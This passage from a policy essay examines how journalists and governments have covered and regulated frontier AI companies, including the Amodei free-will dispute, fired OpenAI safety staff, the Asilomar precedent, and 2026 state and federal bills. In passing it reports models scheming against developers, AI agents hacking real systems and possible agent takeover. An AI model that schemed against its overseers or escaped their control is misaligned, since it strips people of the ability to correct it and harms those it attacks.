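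The replies Mills quotes do not dispute any of this. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Parts of the account also match what people have said under their own names. For instance, OpenAI's chief scientist had already written that reading a model's reasoning was becoming less reliable.

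Nobody outside the companies can establish how many employees "many" means. Two dozen people are a small fraction of two companies with thousands of staff, and a person "familiar with" a debate may not work at either one. They may also have talked to one another, which would make their agreement less significant. The report is good evidence of a serious argument inside the companies, but weaker evidence of who is winning it.

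It also revealed an option that outsiders would otherwise have had little chance to discuss. According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The public directly sees a company's decisions only at release, so this policy might make people safer from misuse but leave them knowing much less.

The reaction was mainly political. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, concluded that companies should not decide alone. He complains in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026)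 that Washington has left release decisions to chief executives with enormous financial conflicts of interest. He wants independent scientific panels to review models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines.

The next day, Mills (2026) published a more contentious story, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. She reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. By her account, they reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars are shown to be safer.

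This story rested on three kinds of evidence. The claim about opinion inside Anthropic came from unnamed people, so readers cannot check it. A slide about the company's vision, revealed in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but it was several years old. The rest was Amodei's public record, which anyone can look up. In February he told The New York Times that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Mills also reported that Amodei expected people to want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

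Amodei replied on X that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes much of his post. He compares government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions, and argues that people should not give up self-determination even if the promise were true. He accuses the Axios article of confusing AI governing society with AI carrying out a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by the story and said it had covered Anthropic's response at length, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

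His objection to the headline is fair, since letting an AI make a medical or driving decision is far from surrendering free will. The passage about distributing resources is closer to government, but he offered it as one possible future and said the AI's judgments could derive from human values. AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, notes that his denial did not address his earlier remarks. It also compares his new statement that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement with Anthropic's share filing, in which the company wrote that each Claude model speeds up work on the next.

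So the story was partly overstated, but it got Amodei, the head of a leading company, to state his position publicly. He wrote that he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He did not say how much autonomy should be allowed. The dispute also suited his competitors. Altman had said that month that losing all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch" for curing cancer, and Alexandr Wang of Meta had rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Amodei accused rivals of using such phrases for commercial and political positioning. Because Mills's sources are anonymous, her readers cannot tell whether any of the sources work for a company that benefits when Anthropic looks dangerous.

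### What the sources risk

If Jacob Coxon was right that AI executives soften their wording for the press, then official interviews systematically understate what the companies believe, and reporters need sources who will talk without the company's permission.

Such people have reason to be careful. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, but all of them disputed this. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster NPR, Balesni denies sharing any intellectual property. He says he heard on his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organizations. The three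 warned that their dismissal was frightening former colleagues into silence.

The report leaves unclear who is right, because OpenAI did not publish its evidence and none of the three answered NPR's requests for an interview. But the effect on other employees hardly depends on that. If staff believe they can lose their jobs for talking too freely to evaluators the company itself invited, they will be even warier of reporters. Whistleblower laws may protect some of them, but those laws don't cover everything employees might want to tell a journalist.

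Leaks sometimes give reporters material that official outsiders don't get. OpenAI's embedded assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, but in October a set of them reached the reporter Garrison Lovely. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses them to describe the politics inside the company. In April The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman that drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Amodei. *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (Semafor, 2026) quotes the magazine as saying the memos amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

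Readers got this fuller account more than two years after OpenAI's directors fired Altman without explaining why, too late to affect the outcome. One of the people behind the memos now runs OpenAI's chief rival, which is a reason to look for other evidence, though it doesn't make the memos false.

A company can also punish a reporter directly by refusing to talk to her. In 2005 Google stopped speaking to the technology site CNET after the site published personal details about Google's chief executive that a reporter had found with Google's search engine. CNET could carry on without interviews, but a reporter who covers only three or four companies, and whose competitors still get early briefings, has more to lose.

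Journalists can have access to AI companies without being corrupted by it. FAR.AI's *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025) describes a workshop in Washington at which researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI explained to journalists how models become misaligned or scheme against their developers. Evan Hubinger presented work that Anthropic had not yet published. Reporters who understand the subject will write better stories and be harder to mislead. However, only some of the sessions were on the record, and the speakers came mainly from research and policy circles that take these risks seriously. A journalist who learned the field there might regard people outside those circles as less expert.

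### Who is quoted and who pays

In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the University of Oxford examined 760 articles on AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to an industry product, announcement or initiative. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government.

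In a 2025 study, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund analyzed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles published on widely read English-language news sites in the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. After the launch, attention to AI rose tenfold, and coverage focused more on experts and political leaders and linked AI more closely with danger. This seems better than reprinting product announcements, though the "experts" include people who work for AI companies. A reporter who quotes one executive on the benefits of AI and another on its dangers has still heard only from the industry. Ordinary people, who have the strongest complaint under the second form of the argument, are not experts and may appear only in a poll.

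Both studies predate the coverage of September 2026, which critics thought was worse. Karl Bode, who writes about technology and telecommunications policy, argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) that ad-funded news outlets repeated unsupported claims of extinction. He noticed that words like "corruption" and "deregulation" hardly appeared in the coverage, though he thinks the deadlier problem is that American regulators no longer work. His complaint about neglected subjects is plausible, but his account of the warnings is less fair. He treats them as claims that software will become aware in the way humans are, and neither Hubinger nor Amodei bases his fears on that.

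The press can also make a warning look better supported than it is. Lichtenberg cites the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people come to believe something because they keep hearing it, then repeat it themselves. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones.

Another worry is how AI journalism is funded. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has pledged $10 million for reporting on AI by the end of 2027, starting with $480,000 for an NPR video podcast (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, describes the center as close to the AI safety movement, and the center also co-hosted the Washington workshop. A reader who thinks the risks are exaggerated may reasonably wonder whether such money leads editors to commission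 more stories about catastrophe than they otherwise would.

OpenAI has become the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, Tofel writes in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026). By his count, it has given newsrooms $25 million in cash within a few years, many times what Microsoft and Google have given, while Anthropic has given nothing. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, opposes newsrooms vetting their donors, because a list of banned donors makes people doubt the coverage of everyone on it. He still urges caution about OpenAI, and he discloses that two of the organizations that distribute its money are occasional clients of his. One of them, the Lenfest Institute, received a further $10 million from OpenAI in September, half in cash and half in credits for its products, Abu-Fadel reports in *OpenAI adds another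 $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026).

Almost every outlet that broke the stories in this section has some financial connection with OpenAI. Vox's parent company licensed its articles to OpenAI a week after Piper's second report. The Wall Street Journal's owner signed a similar deal that month, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. OpenAI has paid for Axios to open local newsletters, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Axios still published Mills's report on OpenAI's frightened employees, which is some evidence that such deals do not prevent unfavorable coverage, though nobody can count the stories that editors decided not to pursue.

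### The reporter inside the bomb project

There is a precedent for giving a journalist inside access to the development of a dangerous technology. In the spring of 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build the atomic bomb, recruited William Laurence, a science reporter at The New York Times. Laurence had been writing about the energy in uranium since before the United States entered the war, and few journalists understood it better.

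The War Department let him tour the secret sites, interview the scientists and watch the first test in New Mexico in July. In return he worked for the project. He wrote press releases in advance, including versions to explain away the test if it went badly wrong, and newspapers across the country relied on his material after the bombing of Hiroshima. On August 9 he flew in a plane accompanying the mission to Nagasaki. In his account he asked himself whether he felt pity for the people about to die, and answered that he did not when he thought of Pearl Harbor.

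That September the Australian reporter Wilfred Burchett wrote from Hiroshima about survivors of the explosion who were dying of a mysterious illness. Groves took journalists to the New Mexico test site to rebut such reports, and Laurence wrote a front-page article that presented the Japanese accounts of radiation deaths as propaganda. Radiation had killed many people. Laurence won a Pulitzer Prize in 1946 for his work on the bomb, and critics have since asked the prize's board to revoke it.

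His access gave the public an early, vivid and technically competent account of a project that it might otherwise have learned about only from officials. But he could publish nothing until the government had used the bomb, so his presence gave nobody outside the project a chance to object. By the time he could write freely, he was defending the project, and the reporter who found out about the radiation had no official access.

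Wartime censorship explains part of this, and AI companies have no comparable power over newspapers. But a reporter who signed a confidentiality agreement with an AI company would face two of the same pressures. She would have to keep quiet until the company allowed her to speak, and she would spend months among people who believed their work was necessary.

### Sixteen reporters at Asilomar

Thirty years later, biologists tried a much looser arrangement. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar to debate whether and how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA. The organizers also admitted sixteen reporters, more than they had planned, after journalists protested. The reporters could attend the sessions if they published nothing until the meeting ended a few days later.

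The condition let scientists argue and change their minds without being reported on the next morning. It also meant that reporters heard the whole debate before writing about it. The organizers had no right to approve the reporters' articles. Michael Rogers wrote a long, unflattering account for Rolling Stone. He described how confused much of the discussion was, and how lawyers focused people's attention before the final vote by explaining at an evening session that scientists might be liable for any harm.

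Asilomar gave the public no power. Scientists had set the agenda, which largely left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and reporters could not add to it. But people elsewhere could now read what the experts disagreed about, and by the following year the dispute had reached the Cambridge City Council.

The delay did the public little harm, because the meeting lasted less than a week and no laboratory could do anything irreversible in that time. A similar promise at an AI company would do more harm if the debate concerned a model that the company planned to release, or to start using internally, before the delay ended.

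### A seat, an observer's place or guaranteed access

People who want journalists to take part in decisions about AGI could mean several things. The most ambitious is a voting seat on a board or trust. A journalist could also attend meetings as an observer, without a vote. With guaranteed access, a reporter would not attend, but she and her competitors would have a right to certain information.

| Arrangement | Level of participation | What the journalist could publish | Nearest precedent |
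|---|---|---|---|
| A seat | Decide or block, with others | Very little while she serves | Laurence, though he had no vote |
| An observer's place | Be informed | Nothing, or everything after a delay | Asilomar |
| Guaranteed access | Be informed, and perhaps inspect | Whatever she learns | Reporters in a courtroom |

There is a good case for giving a journalist a seat among an AI company's trustees or directors, who mostly come from business, government and research. Good reporters are used to asking simple questions that specialists have stopped asking, and to noticing when an answer avoids the question. OpenAI's directors in 2023 also badly needed someone who knew how to explain a decision to people outside the board.

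But a director has a duty to keep the company's secrets. Anthropic's shares now trade on a stock exchange, so its directors constantly learn things that could move the share price, and one who published them would soon be sued. A journalist on the board would therefore know more about the company than other reporters but be free to publish less than they are. She would also share responsibility for the board's decisions. If she voted to release a model that later did serious harm, readers would distrust her report on what went wrong, and she might doubt it too.

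An employee who wants to report misconduct would also hesitate to call a reporter who is one of the people in charge. If a company chose the journalist, it would probably prefer one whose coverage it likes, and even a fair choice would give one news organization a privilege its competitors lack. She would also be making or blocking decisions for people who never elected her.

Some of these objections no longer apply if a journalist gives up reporting. Alan Rusbridger had stopped editing The Guardian before he joined Meta's Oversight Board, and there is no obvious reason to keep former journalists off such bodies. They would be ordinary trustees with a useful background, and the public would still need reporters to watch them.

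A journalist who attends board meetings as an observer isn't responsible for the board's votes, but she may still be bound to secrecy. Companies that let investors send observers to board meetings usually make them sign confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, a journalist would give up her freedom to publish just to listen. The position makes sense only if she can publish after a fixed period, as at Asilomar.

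Companies would object that managers will not speak frankly in front of a reporter. In 1993 the members of the American central bank's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public after five years. In a 2018 study, the economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after. They found signs that members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more, and the first effect seemed stronger. So the objection has some merit, but publicity also appears to improve the work. A five-year delay would be far too long for AI, because a model may be obsolete within months.

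Guaranteeing journalists access would require less of everyone than giving them a role in decisions. The US Supreme Court recognized in 1980 that the press and the public have a constitutional right to attend criminal trials, but that right gives reporters no part in the verdict. An AI company could offer similar access without opening every meeting. It could publish each major decision on training, internal use or release within a set number of days, naming those who made it and including any dissent, and answer questions about it from any news organization. It could let evaluators discuss their findings with the press. It could also promise in writing not to punish employees for telling a journalist about a safety problem, as long as they withheld details that would help someone build a weapon or steal a model.

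A company could still hide something by writing a bland record, and reporters would still need leaks to uncover it, which is a reason to keep journalists independent enough to receive them. Piper had no seat at OpenAI and no agreement with it, and former employees trusted her with the contracts its executives had signed.

If journalists have access to a company but no power over it, the company may read their story and carry on. OpenAI gave way in 2024 because its staff were angry and it had little to lose by conceding. Publicity might not sway a company that believed it was weeks away from superintelligence and that a rival was close behind. Reporters could still warn the people with the authority to stop the company, if they learned of its decision before it acted. An Asilomar-style embargo at an AI company would therefore have to end before the training run or release it covered, and the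 company should not be able to extend it.

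## What governments have done with the warnings

Only a government can force an unwilling AI company to stop. American lawmakers have quoted company leaders' warnings since 2023, but the laws they have passed mostly require companies to disclose more. None of these laws lets anyone outside a company block a dangerous model before its release. The Trump administration has restricted several models anyway, partly with powers that Congress created for other purposes.

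### The hearing of May 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 sentence about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman had still not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

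He also asked for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate and pleading for regulation.

Congress did not create the agency. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing system that September, but it never became law. President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By May 2025, two years after Altman asked for the agency, his request had led to no federal statute, and he had changed his mind. He told another Senate committee that month that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

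### Three state laws

California came closer to acting on the warnings alone. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Myrow reported in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* that developers would have had to keep their models from causing harms that AI leaders had publicly warned about, such as attacks on critical infrastructure and help with biological weapons. The attorney general could have sued them if people came to harm. Elon Musk defended the bill, while Nancy Pelosi called it well intentioned but ill informed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

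He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 signed a milder law, SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, a much lower threshold than the thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

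New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

A company can comply with such a law without revealing much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He reads the framework as written for the law and the policy as the one meant "for real". Anthropic publishes both, so the public loses little information, but California can penalize the company only for breaking the SB 53 framework.

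### A secret review and a voluntary accord

In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a system that lets companies give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that officials privately admitted a hands-off approach was untenable, and that they had improvised because they feared cyberattacks.

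The companies agreed to the review system at a White House meeting in August, but the administration decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the system covers, using tests that may be classified. A person familiar with the briefing said the government had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The system also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

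On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind. The signers promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines that followed. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal controls in place, and an independent committee of its board is to review its compliance.

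Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law.

| Measure | Who sees inside the company | Who can block a model | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The state's emergency office, through reports | Nobody outside the company | Company frameworks and, from 2027, anonymized summaries of incidents |
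| RAISE Act, New York | A state office, through reports | Nobody outside the company | Company frameworks |
| SB 315, Illinois | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Nobody outside the company | Company frameworks |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal reviewers, if the company agrees | Nobody under the order itself | The order, but not the review system |
| September 2026 accord | Auditors whom the company hires | Nobody outside the company | The promises and their deadlines |

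Governments have the least power over a release under the measures that give the public the most information. The federal government did stop models in June, but outsiders cannot check what standard it applied.

### What the leaders ask for

By midsummer, the heads of three leading companies had each published a plan for outside testing of frontier models. Axios compares each plan to an existing regulator. Dario Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe airplane. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, prefers a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that supervises American stockbrokers. Altman favors one like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. In June, OpenAI published a more detailed plan for the United States, built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),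 the Commerce Department's testing body.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | A government agency, or private testers it authorizes | The government, from the start |
| Hassabis | A standards body that the industry funds and the federal government oversees | Nobody at first, though passing its review could later become a condition for selling a model |
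| Altman | An international forum led by the United States, which would certify countries and companies | The forum, by withholding access to markets and frontier models |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI | Nobody outside the company |

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines OpenAI's plan provision by provision. OpenAI writes in the plan that no single company should decide how fast AI advances and that these choices belong to democratic processes. The plan would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and a company could release a model against its advice if the company published the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

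Khan objects that the system would constrain companies least when the evaluator was most overloaded. She suggests that a missed deadline should trigger a limited extension instead. She accepts that a single government censor is something to avoid for a legitimate reason, but disclosure would not prevent a catastrophic release, and liability would not undo it.

She also finds that the plan depends on measuring recursive self-improvement and loss of control, which there is no agreed way to do yet. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop a measure together with the companies, and whoever defines it largely determines what counts as dangerous. Several of the obligations depend on the term "severe risk", which has no definition. In 2022 Congress told companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents count.

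OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress passed such a law before CAISI was ready, companies would no longer have to follow the state rules, and the federal ones would not yet work. Khan doubts that the plan needs a new industry of private assessors, since the government could examine about five developers itself.

Amodei's plan would give outsiders more power. In June, he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse a release because of risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted safeguards against political favoritism. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.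 Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that under these principles a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before making its models more capable.

The main change since June is that the rules would apply earlier, before a company trains a model or uses it internally. Amodei also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and he does not want compliance with the new law to protect a company from lawsuits.

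Mowshowitz supports all of this but asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they are good enough. He cannot see how to specify a report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game. The large companies already test their models, so requiring tests adds little unless a bad result has consequences. Amodei would let the government block a model, but his outline does not settle how bad a result would have to be for the government to do so.

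### What the companies lobbied for

The companies' lobbying only partly matches these requests. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became a major personal donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. But in its June 2026 plan, OpenAI praised the RAISE Act, SB 53 and SB 315 as a foundation for federal law.

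Anthropic's actions have been closer to its public statements. It sought amendments that weakened SB 1047, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei says the company supported SB 53 and helped pass the New York and Illinois laws. He publicly fought a 2025 attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation.

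Commercial interest may still explain some of this. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and the leading company has less to lose from a slower pace than those trying to catch up. But OpenAI is now comfortable with disclosure and still resists an outside veto in the United States, while Anthropic now accepts one.

### The bills before Congress

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals that had gone further by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

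| Proposal | Who tests the models | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organizations | A company needs approval before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight |

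The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Evaluators would test models before companies use them internally, so the law would cover systems the public never sees. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is longer than the 6 to 12 months Amodei gave companies before a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet.

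Placing the regulator in the Commerce Department would make its rules more visible than the current review is. Representative Lori Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Such an agency normally has to publish drafts of its binding rules and let people comment. The regulator could still keep the evidence about a particular model confidential, so the public might learn that the government had blocked a model but not exactly why.

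A narrower bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would make developers submit models to the NSA before release and generally carry out its recommendations. But it has the same weakness as OpenAI's plan, because a company could release the model if the agency ran out of time. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a more radical framework, under which Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. This is the most direct attempt by a member of Congress to give outsiders a say within the companies, though Jayapal has not yet turned it into a bill.

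Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements. Executives who broke the law could spend decades in prison, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Regulators would have to decide when a system counts as superintelligent, which would be difficult because AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others.

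### Protection for employees who speak

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Companies may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the authority to deal with it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

Reporters and outside evaluators are not on that list. An engineer who improves a model's coding skills and notices something alarming may not be covered at all. The law would therefore do little for someone in the position of Mikita Balesni, who says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations.

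Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of OpenAI's plan to turn into law, because Congress can copy older statutes on corporate fraud. But an employee who sued over her dismissal would have to show that she had reported something the law covers, and the plan's categories are too vague for that. A separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been before Congress since 2025. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that such protections could win large majorities in both parties.

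### Warnings, incidents and votes

Lawmakers have cited the warnings when calling for action. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that experts and industry executives were delivering a clear message and that Congress must heed it. Common Dreams reported that in November Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies needed to warn Congress before it acted. Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton in support of a pause and a ban.

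A politician quotes the arguments he expects to persuade people, but he may hold his position for other reasons. Sanders, for example, wanted to restrain large technology companies long before any of them warned about superintelligence.

The timing of the AI Kill Switch Act suggests that an incident prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

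Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act explain their support for it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs says that AI companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies. Don Beyer cites recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts".

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. The poll question combined two issues, so a voter angry about electricity bills could have answered yes without thinking about extinction. Wiblin, who wants strong AI legislation, guesses that AI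 was only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash.

The clearest sign of the leaders' influence is in the details of the proposals. Amodei asked for embedded evaluators and limits on speed in September. Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside the companies the next day, and the SAFE AI Act now includes government evaluators and limits on the growth of capabilities. The resemblance is close, though lawmakers could have thought of these measures themselves. The influence is harder to see on state laws, because Trahan proposed keeping stronger state rules eleven days before Amodei asked for the same thing in his November essay.

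Comparing 2023 with 2026 suggests that warnings alone can get governments to consider a subject and perhaps produce disclosure rules, as in California. Serious federal bills to block models came only after AI agents had broken into real systems. The comparison is imperfect because the same incidents also made the leaders' warnings more urgent.

### The case against licensing

A person can believe the warnings and still oppose a license for AI models. The computer scientist Andrew Ng opposed SB 1047, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, so its makers cannot know how people will use it or exactly what the law expects of them. He said the bill would mean paying many lawyers without making AI safer. Amodei himself makes part of the same case. He notes that regulators often lack the information they need, and says this is why Anthropic favored transparency over stricter rules in the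 early years.

The objection is strongest for loss of control. A license is useful only if the regulator can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and nobody has an accepted test for that. The regulator could approve a dangerous model because its test is too weak, or needlessly keep a useful one off the market because its test is too strict.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was already building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, and that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. This is a good argument against secret licensing, but it also weakens the case for having no licensing law. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as, in effect, a formal version of current practice. If officials will restrict models in an emergency whatever the law says, companies are better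 off knowing the standard in advance and being able to challenge a decision in court.

Like governments, the companies have to make decisions about these models without good tests. A regulator could put the burden of proof on the companies, so that uncertainty would delay a release rather than allow it. Elected officials should judge whether that is worth the benefits lost to delay.

### Government as the public's representative

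Unlike a trustee, evaluator or reporter, an elected government can bind every company in the country at once, punish a company that lies, and be replaced by voters. In November, voters replaced the majority in Congress.

But elections give voters little control over a policy they cannot see. The administration reviews models under unpublished rules, which some of the companies under review discussed in private. Officials may have good reasons to hide which tests would reveal a dangerous cyber capability, but it is harder to justify hiding who makes the decision or how long a company must wait for it.

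The government also needs the companies' expertise. Khan notes that a credible evaluator would have to hire people from frontier laboratories, because hardly anyone else knows enough, and OpenAI's plan proposes no conflict-of-interest rules for people who move between the evaluator and the laboratories. One draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, which has to compete with the companies for staff.

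A government may also understand the warnings and still choose fast development. After Amodei's September essay, Altman and Musk endorsed a slower pace, but Trump did not. He says nobody can hold AI development back, and he has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he sees the industry as critical to global competition and an engine for the stock market. The accord adopted some of the safety checks the leaders had asked for but left out a binding limit on speed, the main point of Amodei's essay.

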